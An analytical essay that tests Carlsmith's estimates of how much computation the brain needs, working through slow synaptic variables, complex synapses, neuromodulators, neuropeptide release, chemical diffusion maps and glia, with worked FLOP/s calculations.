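The figure for synapses can be reduced if the slow variable only changes how a synapse responds to spikes, because its value then doesn't matter until the next spike arrives. If the variable also fades in a regular way, the program can wait for that spike and calculate all the fading at once. It would then need 10 FLOPs per spike, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in total, which is still 10 times the simplest baseline but well within the 100 FLOPs per spike that Carlsmith allows at the top of his range. This doesn't work if the variable depends on surroundings that keep changing in ways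 the program can't calculate in one step.

A program can sometimes replace thousands of variables with one. Brette and colleagues describe a neuron whose synaptic effects all fade at the same rate and add up. The neuron responds only to the total, so the model can track that instead of each synapse's contribution. The method fails if a synapse's response depends on its own current state, for example because it is already close to its maximum. It also fails if each synapse has to store something different, as in learning. Signals that reach many cells at once can also reduce the number of variables.

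Processes that don't involve synapses can also add variables. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that he couldn't rule out a large total from slow processes such as neuropeptide signaling, because there might be so many of them, with so many possible states and such complex interactions. Suppose each neuron responds to 100 chemicals and every pair of them interacts, which makes 4,950 pairs. At two FLOPs per pair and one update per second, 10¹¹ neurons would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the amount that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough for the whole brain. Real interactions are probably much sparser, but even one update per second doesn't guarantee a small total.

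### Rare changes and frequent calculations in learning

Learning involves processes at many speeds, and Carlsmith relies partly on their timescales to estimate how much computation learning needs. He suggests that this computation "might well be in the noise" compared with ordinary transmission at synapses. The argument from timescales is strongest for changes in the brain's wiring. In adult mice, up to 5% of dendritic spines change every two weeks. If human synapses changed that fast, there would be one change for every 2.4 million to 24 million spikes through synapses. New neurons are rarer still, with estimates for adult humans of hundreds per day or fewer.

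Carlsmith also reports neuroscientist Erik De Schutter's remark that networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens of minutes. If 5% of 10¹⁵ synapses changed every half hour instead of every two weeks, and each change took 10,000 FLOPs, the total would be about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Assuming this rate of change for the whole brain is extreme, but the result is within Carlsmith's range and no longer negligible.

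The bigger uncertainty is how the brain decides which connections to change. Carlsmith points out that a change can be rare while the calculations behind it are frequent. If a synapse disappears after being useless for a month, for example, the brain has to track its usefulness throughout that month. Adding one number to a running score at every spike would by itself take as much computation as the one-FLOP baseline.

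Various kinds of chemical computation in synapses occur over seconds, according to work Carlsmith cites by Upinder Bhalla, one of the researchers behind the multirate simulation. Bhalla also suggests that each neuron performs a million such "computations per second", which is possible because many slow reactions can take place in a neuron at once. Across 10¹¹ neurons that makes 10¹⁷ per second, so if each took one FLOP to reproduce, the total would match the top of Carlsmith's range. It isn't clear that a model would need to reproduce them all, or that one FLOP each is the right estimate.

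### Synapses with fast and slow parts

In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) propose a well-known theory in which every synapse has a series of slow variables. A synapse that changes easily records new memories well but soon overwrites old ones, while one that resists change keeps old memories but records new ones only faintly. Benna and Fusi solve this problem by combining fast and slow parts in the same synapse.

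They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The liquid then gradually evens out along the row. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before, and each tube carries half as much, so each level changes about four times more slowly than the previous one. Liquid also flows back, which lets the slow beakers pull the first one towards its older values. In equations, the level u of beaker k changes according to:

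C_k × (rate of change of u_k) = g_(k−1) × (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k × (u_(k+1) − u_k)

Here C_k is the width of the beaker, and g_(k−1) and g_k are the sizes of the tubes on either side. A memory's trace in the first beaker fades as one over the square root of time, much more slowly than exponential decay.

With this design, the number of memories a network can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses. In previous models it grew only with the square root, so 10,000 times as many synapses held 100 times as many memories. Benna and Fusi calculated this for random, unrelated memories and an ideal observer who could read every synapse, so a real brain might recover less. The chain can be short because the number of beakers grows only with the logarithm of the time a memory must last. If the first beaker works on a scale of one second, 17 beakers are enough to reach a scale of more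 than 80 years.

The theory may apply more to the brain than to a computer. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) explains that complex synapses are important when synapses can change only with limited precision, as biological ones do. A computer can store a connection strength very precisely, so it might not need the extra variables to hold as many memories. However, some evidence suggests that they help artificial networks too.

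Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, tested the design in a small neural network that learned two simple games by trial and error, balancing a pole on a moving cart and catching falling fruit. They switched games every 20,000 rounds and erased the stored examples from the previous game, so the network couldn't practise both at once. Networks with ordinary connections learned to balance the pole at first, but after a period of catching fruit they relearned it with great difficulty or not at all. The network with Benna–Fusi connections relearned it quickly every time. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) cites the result as evidence that such synapses can reduce forgetting across several tasks. The benefit may not extend to harder tasks, since in early tests on Atari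 video games with larger networks, Kaplanis and colleagues had difficulty getting complex synapses to perform as well as ordinary ones.

Each connection had 30 variables, including its strength, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run as the ordinary version, because the researchers used longer time steps. After each batch of 64 training examples, they replaced the chain's 64 updates with one update 64 times as long. If the chain accounted for all the extra running time, performing every update would have made the program take roughly 30 to 65 times as long as the ordinary version. They couldn't have lengthened the steps indefinitely, because the liquid would have started to slosh back and forth between the first two beakers. All 30 variables had to use a step short enough for the fastest pair, although most changed far more slowly.

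The running time of a small program that also had to play the games is a poor guide to FLOPs per synapse. Carlsmith's own very uncertain estimate is that this kind of model takes 2 to 30 times the FLOPs of a model with one number per synapse. Counting operations directly gives a better idea of the computation needed. Updating one beaker takes about six FLOPs, so updating all 30 takes about 180. Doing this at every spike would exceed the 100 FLOPs that Carlsmith allows for learning. But if each beaker needs updating only a quarter as often as the one before it, the whole chain takes 6 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...), or about eight FLOPs per spike. Kaplanis and colleagues didn't test such a schedule, and it would still require storing 30 numbers for every synapse.

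Whether eight FLOPs per spike is a lot depends on the baseline. Pearlmutter expects learning to roughly double the computation, because backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, adds about that much. Eight more FLOPs would far exceed a doubling if transmission takes one FLOP per spike, but would be well within it if transmission takes 100. He thinks researchers understand this factor of two, since backpropagation works in large systems and they have worked to make it efficient. But Kaplanis and colleagues also trained their ordinary networks with backpropagation, and those were the ones that forgot how to balance the pole. Carlsmith says he could be persuaded to raise his estimate if a more complex model of learning solved, in a biologically plausible way, a problem that simpler models couldn't. He gives Benna and Fusi's model as an example of such an argument, and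 his allowance of 100 FLOPs per spike already covers his higher estimate for it.

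## How broadcasting and rarity limit the number of operations

Slowness reduces how often a model has to update each variable. Broadcasting can reduce the number of variables, because a signal that is the same for a million cells needs one value instead of a million. Rarity can reduce the number of events. A model might therefore need little extra computation to represent neuromodulators, which reach many cells at once, and neuropeptides, which neurons seldom release. But it also has to compute how each receiving cell responds, which can take far more arithmetic than the signal itself.

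### The argument from bits

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019), Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, describes neuromodulation as the dominant form of global signaling in the brain. He thinks global, or broadcast, signals may be very important to how a model functions but won't add much computational burden, because specifying a global signal takes fewer bits, "almost by definition".

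Seven bits, the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, can distinguish 128 levels, which is about the precision Koch thinks a neuron can use. A model that broadcasts one such level every second sends 7 bits per second, however many cells receive it. Sending a separate level to each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons at that rate would take 7 × 10¹¹ bits per second, and sending one to each synapse would take at least 7 × 10¹⁴.

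Zador applies the same reasoning to the weak electric fields around active neurons. He doubts that they matter for information processing, but thinks they would take comparatively little compute to model even if they did, since they too are a form of global signaling. Carlsmith similarly expects units that exchange individual messages to be better equipped for complex processing than units that can only signal to a group. He adds that there is "no conceptual necessity" here, because a spatially imprecise signal could still be very complex or very widespread.

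Zador says that gut feeling and scientific taste largely shape his views about which mechanisms matter, so the argument has to be judged on its merits. The argument is also about the size of the message. A model has to compute the message and then apply it to every cell it reaches, and Zador doesn't separate these two steps.

### Computing a signal and applying it

A broadcast signal usually takes little extra computation. The neurons that release a neuromodulator are ordinary neurons, so Carlsmith's baseline already includes the computation that determines when they fire. The model only has to add up their spikes and let the total fade. If 1% of the brain's neurons released a particular chemical and each fired once per second, one addition per spike would take 10⁹ FLOP/s, or 0.01% of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range.

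Applying the signal is different, because the work grows with the number of recipients. Suppose the chemical multiplies the strength of a cell's inputs by some factor. A model could do this in several ways:

- Rescale each neuron once per second: 10¹¹ multiplications per second
- Multiply at every spike through a synapse: 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second
- Rescale each synapse once per second: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second

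The simplest baseline uses one FLOP per spike, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An extra multiplication at every spike therefore at most doubles the total, and adds only 1% if each spike already takes 100 FLOPs. Rescaling every synapse once per second takes one to ten times as many operations as the simplest baseline, depending on how often spikes arrive. All three methods apply the same 7-bit message, but the number of operations they need differs by a factor of at least 1,000.

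Zador points out elsewhere in the conversation that a process at every synapse is computationally very different from one that happens only at the cell body. The same distinction determines how much computation it takes to apply a broadcast. A simple model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Halving every input has the same effect as doubling the threshold, so the model can change just one number per neuron. If the broadcast chemical strengthens one class of synapse and weakens another, the model can keep two totals per neuron and scale each separately. The model needs a multiplication at every spike only if every synapse responds in its own way.

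*Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours* (2018) describes two artificial networks, one of which computes a short list of numbers from the context and sends the same list to every neuron in the other. The list adjusts how steeply each neuron's output rises with its input, and where the rise begins. The number of added parameters grows with the number of neurons. If the signal adjusted individual connections instead, the number would grow with the number of connections, and the human brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many connections as neurons.

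Modeling several chemicals at once takes more operations. If 100 chemicals each changed every neuron's response, combining their effects into one factor per neuron once per second would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Applying each effect separately at every spike would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which reaches the top of Carlsmith's range.

### Networks that a small signal can switch

In simulations, a signal with very little content can change what a network does. In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues (2021) trained networks of 200 artificial neurons to respond to the presence or absence of a pulse. Without a modulator, the correct output was 1 after a pulse and 0 if there was no pulse; with the modulator, these became 0 and −1. The modulator was a single number, 0.5, chosen in advance and multiplied by every connection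 in the network.

After training, the connections stayed fixed, and the factor alone switched the network between the two behaviours. In a harder version, the researchers divided the network into groups and applied a modulator to one group at a time, and a single network learned nine behaviours. Using nine different strengths of one modulator instead also allowed a network to learn nine behaviours.

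The switch takes very little arithmetic. Each network had about 32,000 connections, and simulating one second took 200 time steps. At one multiplication and one addition per connection per step, that is about 13 million FLOPs. Rescaling every connection once adds 32,000 FLOPs, or 0.25%. However, the network used each connection 200 times per second, whereas Carlsmith assumes that a synapse in the brain receives at most about one spike per second. The same rescaling would therefore add a much larger percentage to his baseline.

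Tsuda and colleagues also tested the networks at untrained doses. They trained some networks to match the sugar responses of fruit flies that were either well fed or starved for two days, using a modulator factor of 5 to represent starvation. At a factor of 3, the networks responded much like flies starved for one day. Changing a single number can therefore produce gradual transitions, at least in a small network, which partly answers Marder's concern that models jump between states. But networks that performed equally well at the extremes differed at intermediate doses. In another test, the dose that produced half the full effect varied about threefold across 29 networks. To match a particular animal's intermediate states, a modeler would also need to find the right connection strengths.

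In those experiments the researchers set the modulator by hand. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, let a network compute its own. A small network of five neurons, which changed ten times more slowly, controlled a larger network of 100. The larger network's connections were a mixture of three fixed patterns, and the small network produced three numbers that turned each pattern up or down:

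W(t) = s₁(t) × P₁ + s₂(t) × P₂ + s₃(t) × P₃

Here W is the full set of connection strengths, each P is one pattern, and each s is a number between 0 and 1. The network had to measure the time between two cues and, after a third cue, produce an output that rose steadily for the same length of time. The researchers trained it on four intervals and tested it on shorter and longer ones. On both the trained and the new intervals, it made smaller errors than an unmodulated network with about the same number of parameters.

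They then held each of the three numbers at its starting value, which is close to the test for functional importance described earlier. Performance fell every time. With the third number fixed, the network could no longer adjust how fast its output rose. Yet the equations imply that the small network has only 58 parameters, compared with about 1,000 in the large one. Computing the signal therefore adds roughly 6% to the arithmetic, and applying it takes three more multiplications per time step, one for each pattern.

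Costacurta and colleagues trained the larger network and a 20-neuron version of the controller together on three tasks, then froze the larger network and retrained only the controller on a fourth. The combined system reached high accuracy on the new task more consistently than an unmodulated network whose input connections they retrained. Ordinary networks without the three-pattern restriction can do about as well, so modulation isn't the only way to get this flexibility.

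These networks show that a signal can be important and still need little computation. They are weak evidence about how much computation the brain's signals need, because the researchers designed the networks' signals to have only one or a few numbers.

### When one number isn't enough

Carlsmith asked Marder whether a model could represent a broadcast neuromodulator with one variable, or several neuromodulators with a short list of variables. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, she replied that the model would also have to capture different concentrations. A chemical travels further when neurons release more of it.

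If a brief release of a chemical diffuses in all directions and nothing removes it, its peak concentration falls with the cube of the distance. Releasing eight times as much therefore doubles the distance at which receptors can detect it and affects eight times as much tissue. When the amount released determines which cells respond, one number can represent how strongly the group responds, but not which cells are in it.

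A model could instead keep a map of each chemical. The following figures are an illustration. Divide a 1.2-litre brain into cubes, track 100 chemicals in each, and update every level 10 times per second. Each update adds up the levels in the six neighbouring cubes, allows for spreading and removal, and adds any new release, which takes about 10 FLOPs. The total depends on the size of the cubes:

| Side of each cube | Number of cubes | Average contents of a cube | FLOP/s |
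|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 80,000 neurons | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 micrometres | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 80 neurons | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| 10 micrometres | 1.2 × 10¹² | 80 to 800 synapses | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 micrometre | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | Less than one synapse | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Making the cubes ten times narrower takes 1,000 times as much computation. With 100-micrometre cubes, the map takes about as much computation as the bottom of Carlsmith's range, so it would roughly double a very low estimate and make almost no difference to a high one. With 10-micrometre cubes, it takes ten times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that he thinks is probably enough for the whole brain. Marder's objection is therefore compatible with the chemicals needing little computation if their concentrations vary smoothly over about 100 micrometres, but not if a model has to track differences in concentration from one small cluster of synapses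 to the next.

Finer maps may also need more frequent updates, because molecules cross a cube a tenth as wide in about a hundredth of the time. Small molecules spread through brain tissue at roughly 300 square micrometres per second, so the simplest method of calculation needs an update every five or six seconds for 100-micrometre cubes, but almost 20 updates per second for 10-micrometre cubes. That would nearly double the figure for 10-micrometre cubes, although more sophisticated methods can work with less frequent updates.

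Evidence on how far signals travel is mixed, so it doesn't show which cube size is right. Neuropeptides can spread far enough to suit the coarser map. But serotonin travels only about 8 micrometres on average in one part of the cortex, which suggests a finer map, and some evidence suggests that dopamine acts more locally than a broadcast signal would. Even short-range signals can add up to a smooth level if many nearby sites release the same chemical at similar times. A map could also use different cube sizes for different chemicals. If only five of the 100 chemicals needed 10-micrometre cubes, the total would fall from 1.2 × 10¹⁶ to about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

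Tracking 100 chemicals is reasonable, given how many neuropeptides there are. Özçete and colleagues note that most neurons in the brain release one or more neuropeptides alongside a fast transmitter. Unlike norepinephrine and serotonin, neuropeptides therefore come from sources spread across the brain, which can be as varied as the neurons themselves. But a model wouldn't need to track a chemical where it is absent or where no cell has a receptor for it.

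### Rare releases

Carlsmith treats low frequency as a fairly straightforward reason to expect a mechanism to need fewer FLOP/s, and neuropeptides are his clearest example. The main evidence comes from *Neurotransmitters and peptides* (Leng and Ludwig, 2008), which reviews the neurons that release the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. These neurons sit in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and send axons to the rear of the pituitary gland. Researchers have measured their spikes, the positions of their vesicles (the packets that hold the peptide) and how much hormone they secrete. Leng and Ludwig combined these measurements to estimate how many spikes it takes to release one vesicle.

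Releasing one peptide vesicle at a given site took several hundred spikes, and Carlsmith quotes the figure as about 400. For a neuron that fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, that is one vesicle per site every 7 to 67 minutes. If every synapse in the brain also released peptides at this rate, there would be 2.5 × 10¹⁰ to 2.5 × 10¹² releases per second. Even at 100 FLOPs each, these would need only a quarter of the computation of the simplest baseline.

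But a vesicle of peptide may affect many neurons, whereas a spike at a synapse affects only one. Leng and Ludwig stress that these infrequent events release very large amounts, and Carlsmith cites their estimate that a peptide vesicle may hold more than ten times as many messenger molecules as an ordinary one. On average, about 350 neurons lie within 100 micrometres of any point in the brain. If a model performed one operation for each of them at every release, the total would be almost 90% of the simplest baseline, nearly cancelling the saving from rarity. A chemical map avoids this because the model adds each release to a single cube, which takes one FLOP, and the regular updates handle the remaining computation. Rare events therefore save the most computation when many cells can use the same result.

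The model also has to calculate when each release happens. All of a neuron's release sites receive much the same spikes, so if they behave alike, the model can keep one running count per neuron and calculate the average amount released. That takes at most about 10¹¹ additions per second, whereas doing some arithmetic for every spike at every synapse would again take as many operations as the simplest baseline.

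More recent evidence suggests that release is also rare in the neurons that promote hunger, so rare release may not be peculiar to specialised hormone-releasing cells. *Competition between stochastic neuropeptide signals calibrates the rate of satiation* used a fluorescent sensor to detect the peptide NPY in brain slices. The study stimulated many axons at once with 15.5 flashes of light per second, for between 2 and 16 seconds. It detected a release in only some of the trials and estimated the probability of release at about 15%. Most of the release sites hold a few peptide vesicles among hundreds of ordinary ones. The study also found that release was spatially restricted, so a rare signal is not necessarily broadcast evenly.

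Leng and Ludwig think peptides are released too infrequently to plausibly act with precise timing on specific targets. They describe peptides as "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. If they are right, the rarity of release also supports using a coarser map.

### From few bits to few operations

Zador infers how much computation a signal adds from the number of bits it carries. Several experts suggested a closely related argument about single neurons to Carlsmith, that a neuron probably does something fairly simple because it receives and sends only a limited number of bits. Carlsmith thinks this may well be a good argument, but he isn't sure how it works, and he gives a counterexample.

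RSA-240 is a 240-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but recovering them from the product takes an enormous amount of work. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) reported doing so in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, a record at the time. The number is only 795 bits long, but Carlsmith puts the work at about 900 core-years, or 900 years on a single processor core. At 2.1 billion ticks per second, that is about 6 × 10¹⁹ ticks. This figure is for the best method available, and a better one might need fewer ticks. Boudot and colleagues found that the task took significantly less computation than earlier records had suggested.

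By comparison, Carlsmith estimates that a neuron receives about 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. He assumes that it has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, that each receives one spike per second, and that specifying a spike's timing to the nearest millisecond takes about 10 bits. In less than a tenth of a second, a neuron therefore receives as many bits as RSA-240 contains. The answer to a problem can be even shorter than the question. Deciding whether a long logical formula can be true produces a single bit but may take an enormous amount of computation.

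A signal that takes few bits to describe can still take many operations to compute. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Markus Meister's suggestion that people's movements convey only about 10 to 40 bits per second. If few bits of output meant few operations, the whole brain would need hardly any computation. Similarly, a dopamine level that takes 7 bits to describe could be the result of a long calculation. Much of that calculation would take place in neurons that the baseline already counts, but a low number of bits doesn't imply this.

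When a signal carries few bits, applying it takes limited work, provided that nothing else affects the response. A cell that receives one of 128 levels can have at most 128 different responses, so a model could store them all in a table. But a neuron that responds to 100 chemicals, each with 128 possible levels, receives 700 bits, nearly as many as the number RSA-240 has. A complete table would need 2⁷⁰⁰ entries, which is too many to store, and including the neuron's own state would add still more.

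The argument therefore also needs the biological premise that cells do little computation for each bit of a broadcast signal they produce or receive. There are good reasons to think they do. Spreading and removal are simple physical processes, and Carlsmith observes that neurons don't appear to be factoring numbers. They probably couldn't do so chemically anyway. At Bhalla's figure of a million chemical computations per second, one neuron would need almost two million years to perform as many steps as the processor took to factor RSA-240.

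That physical limit still allows 10¹⁷ computations per second across the whole brain, so it doesn't show that the burden is small. Concluding that broadcast signals add little depends on assuming that a few simple numbers can summarise how all this chemistry affects a cell's output. Researchers could test that assumption on the crab's stomach circuit by giving a model only a few numbers per neuromodulator and checking whether it still produces the right rhythms at every concentration and in every combination.

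## How forecasting reviews discounted glia and neuromodulation

The idea that a few numbers can stand in for the brain's slow chemistry goes back at least to Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that broadcast chemical messages are slow and carry little information. He concluded that a program could probably mimic them with "a modest number of global variables" that its other calculations look up. Carlsmith reaches a similar verdict and quotes Moravec's passage in a footnote. In the years between, a roadmap for copying brains in software and a short web page on glia both argued that glia would add relatively little. None of these writers tested their claims on a working model of the brain.

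### Coarser time steps for slower cells

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated what it would take to scan a particular person's brain and run a software copy of it. They wanted the copy to reproduce the brain's internal workings, whereas Carlsmith requires only matching the brain's task performance, so their figures are higher than his.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that if glial signaling turned out to be significant and fine-grained, a brain emulation would have to include glia in the same way as neurons and would need at least ten times as much storage. But they expected computation to rise "far less steeply", because calcium levels in glia change over seconds or more, which would let a model use longer time steps for them.

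They didn't put a number on this, but an example shows how slower updates reduce the computation. Suppose a model had ten times as many variables for glia as for neurons, and updated the glial ones once per second instead of 1,000 times. If each update took the same amount of arithmetic, glia would add 1% to the computation. The tenfold increase in storage may reflect a belief, common at the time, that glia outnumber neurons ten to one, though later counts found roughly equal numbers.

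Sandberg and Bostrom were more confident that a copy would need neuromodulators. They thought modeling all the modulatory interactions was "probably crucial" because neuromodulators affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Researchers then knew of more than 200 neuromodulators, and the number of unmatched receptors in the human genome suggested that perhaps 50 more transmitters were undiscovered. Sandberg and Bostrom still expected the undiscovered ones to cause only minor problems for modelers, because they would work much like the known ones.

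Sandberg and Bostrom expected more difficulty with modeling how chemicals spread. Simulations they cite suggest that other cells can detect a single release of dopamine up to 20 micrometres away, and that the signal halves every 100 milliseconds. A model could use a coarse grid for a chemical that spreads quickly and widely, but if obstacles between cells hold the chemical back, the grid has to be almost as fine as the neurons. To find out which chemicals need the finer grid, they proposed calculating how far each of the roughly 200 known signaling molecules travels.

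### What chemistry costs at full speed

The roadmap also has a table of processing demands for models with increasing amounts of detail. These are four of its levels:

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections between neurons | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical state of 10¹⁵ small pieces of cells | 10,000 | 10²² |
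| Metabolome | 100 small molecules in each of 10¹⁶ pieces | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | 1,000 proteins and other molecules in each of 10¹⁶ pieces | 10,000 | 10²⁶ |

Going from electrical activity to small molecules multiplies the computation by 1,000. Yet Sandberg and Bostrom update each chemical concentration as often as each voltage, and allow 1,000 FLOPs per update:

10¹⁸ concentrations × 10,000 updates per second × 1,000 FLOPs = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

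If the model updated the concentrations once per second, as their reasoning about glia would suggest for a slow process, the total would be 10²¹ FLOP/s, adding only a tenth to the electrical model. The proteins would take 10²² FLOP/s, about as much as the electrical model. Some concentrations near active synapses certainly change faster, so one update per second is not enough for every concentration. Still, changing the update rate alone can reduce the computation added by chemistry from about a thousand times that of the electrical model to 10% of it.

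Sandberg and Bostrom did use this reasoning for the chemistry of the rest of the body. They counted 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules there, most of which change no faster than once per second, and expected them to be simple to model compared with the brain.

Even the reduced figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s is 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. A slow signal can be a small part of a very detailed model and still take more computation than a simple model of the whole brain. Anyone who says that slow signals add little therefore has to specify the model they are added to and how detailed the model of the slow signals is.

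Participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap disagreed about how much chemistry a copy would need. In an informal poll, most chose a level between spiking networks and the metabolome, inclusive, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in the table. One participant, John Fiala, thought a copy would probably need the metabolome level or finer to capture everything that ion channels and messenger molecules contribute.

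### How fast a calcium wave travels

*Glial Signaling*, a short page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, supports Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that glial signals are slow with a measurement by Newman and Zahs. In 1998, they prodded glial cells in rat retinas and watched calcium waves spread outwards at 13.8 micrometres per second. The largest waves grew to about 400 micrometres across. In retinas that the researchers had removed from the eye and bathed in a solution with added signaling chemicals, the speed was 23.1 micrometres per second. AI Impacts says spikes travel about a million times faster.

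For a wave moving through tissue, travel speed is linked to how often a model must update a variable, although speed doesn't determine update frequency in general. At these speeds a wave takes 0.4 to 0.7 seconds to cross 10 micrometres, so a model that divided the brain into 10-micrometre cubes could follow it from cube to cube with about two updates per second. With 1.2 × 10¹² cubes and 10 FLOPs per update, that would take 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. This is more than the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but only about 2% of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s he thinks is probably enough.

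So these waves probably take little computation to follow. But they are a narrow basis for a claim about glia in general, because Newman and Zahs triggered them by touching the cells. The speed of the waves doesn't show how quickly an astrocyte responds to ordinary activity at a nearby synapse, or how much happens inside one of its branches before a wave begins.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote only that a model wouldn't need such fine time resolution for glia, but AI Impacts quotes this and infers that the "computational role of glial cells is not too great". Inferring functional importance from computational burden is no more valid than the reverse, because a cell that signals only once a minute can still have an important effect.

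The page's overall conclusion is more careful. It says glia may increase the brain's capacity for signaling by a "small factor", but probably don't change its nature or extent. AI Impacts allows that more research could reveal faster communication between glia. It also mentions that some glia may fire spikes, but these make up an estimated 5% to 10% of cells, too few to change a calculation based on neurons much.

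### Four reasons for a small budget

Carlsmith's treatment is the most thorough of the three, and covers chemical signals and glia together with electrical synapses, electric fields and blood flow. He asks four things about each mechanism: how fast it is, how precisely it targets cells, how common it is, and how good the evidence is that it affects task performance. This is how Carlsmith summarises the two groups that include the slow signals:

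| | Chemical signals | Glia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Diffusion and slow receptors limit it | Some local responses within about 100 milliseconds, others over seconds or longer |
| Spatial precision | Low, because the chemicals reach groups of cells | Can respond to events at a single synapse |
| Number or frequency | Very common, though some releases are rare | About as many glia as neurons |
| Evidence of task relevance | Strong | Moderate |

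The case for a small compute budget is different in each column. For chemical signals, the reasons are that they are slow and imprecise. Weak evidence isn't a reason, because nobody doubts that these chemicals affect what people can do. Carlsmith quotes Koch's example of hearing stealthy footsteps at night, when chemical messengers make the heart pound and sharpen the senses.

Imprecision doesn't justify lowering the compute estimate for glia. Researchers once assumed that an astrocyte couldn't confine a calcium signal to one small part of itself, but Carlsmith notes that this appears to be wrong. Slowness justifies lowering the estimate somewhat, because only some glial responses are slow. The remaining reasons to lower it are the number of glia and how little energy they use.

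Task relevance also differs from slowness, imprecision and rarity. Those three are reasons to expect a mechanism to take little computation if a model has to include it, while weak evidence of relevance is a reason to think a model may not have to include it at all. Carlsmith is right that an effect in a dish may not matter in a living brain. But if there were a one in five chance that glia mattered and took 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it would be more sensible to widen the range upwards than to leave them out.

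None of the four considerations produces a number of FLOP/s, and for neuromodulators and neuropeptides Carlsmith doesn't offer one.

### Counting cells

Carlsmith's rough estimate is that including glia would "likely less than double" the budget if the average glial cell took as many FLOP/s as the average neuron. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and a similar number of glia, so counting every glial cell as a neuron would roughly double the total. Astrocytes, for which the evidence is strongest, make up only 20% to 40% of glia by the counts Carlsmith cites, though he warns that these may be unreliable. Counting only astrocytes this way would add 20% to 40%.

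The ratio of glia to neurons varies between regions. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 80% of the brain's neurons. In the cortex, glia outnumber neurons by about 1.5 to one in the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, and by about three to one when the white matter below it is included. If most of the relevant computation happens in the cortex, cell counts alone could justify more than doubling the estimate of computation there.

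A much larger uncertainty is whether a glial cell takes as much computation as a neuron. Carlsmith assumes for convenience that it does, without arguing for it. The resulting estimate is too high if astrocytes mostly do housekeeping. It could be too low if each astrocyte separately tracks the synapses it touches, because in his baseline a neuron's computation comes largely from its thousands of synapses.

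He acknowledges that astrocytes may have more connections than neurons, and cites one estimate that a single human astrocyte covers about two million synapses. That can't be typical of the whole brain, since 2 × 10¹⁰ astrocytes with two million synapses each would cover 4 × 10¹⁶ synapses, at least 40 times as many as the brain has. If each synapse belonged to just one astrocyte, the average astrocyte would cover between 2,500 and 50,000.

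At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, each neuron's share is 10,000 FLOP/s. Assuming an astrocyte needs the same amount, it has 0.2 to 4 FLOP/s for each synapse it covers, enough to update one simple variable per synapse every few seconds. If modeling astrocytes instead took 10 FLOP/s per synapse, they would add 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, making the total 2 to 11 times as large. So "less than double" is a reasonable guess if astrocytes mostly add up what happens around them, but we can't tell from cell counts whether they do.

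### The energy argument

AI Impacts and Carlsmith both point out that neurons use most of the brain's energy. Carlsmith cites a 2012 estimate by Zhu and colleagues that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. By their figures, neurons use 96% of the energy in the cortex's grey matter and 68% in the white matter.

The brain needs a lot of energy, which is scarce, so if glia could process as much information as neurons on a thirtieth of the energy, evolution would presumably have given the brain many more glia and fewer neurons. AI Impacts adds that such a large difference in efficiency between two kinds of computing element in the same organ would be surprising. Both reviews treat this as mild evidence that neurons do most of the brain's computing.

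The 3% figure is uncertain. Carlsmith also cites Lennie's 2003 energy budget for the cortex, in which just maintaining the resting voltage of glia takes 10% of the energy, more than the 4% that Zhu and colleagues leave for all non-neuronal cells in grey matter. On either estimate, glia use far less energy than neurons. If computation were proportional to energy use, glia would add perhaps 3% to 20% to the total.

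But there are good reasons to doubt that computation follows energy so closely. A neuron uses much of its energy to pump charged particles back across its membrane so that it can send the next spike. It needs this energy because it sends fast electrical signals over long distances. An astrocyte that signals with slow chemical changes over short distances may avoid most of this energy use, whatever it is computing.

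The number of FLOP/s also depends on the model. Simulating a neuron takes 100 FLOP/s with a crude firing rule and a million with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, but the real neuron uses the same energy in either case. In his discussion of learning, Carlsmith makes the general point that a detailed model of a process that uses very little energy can still take a great deal of computation.

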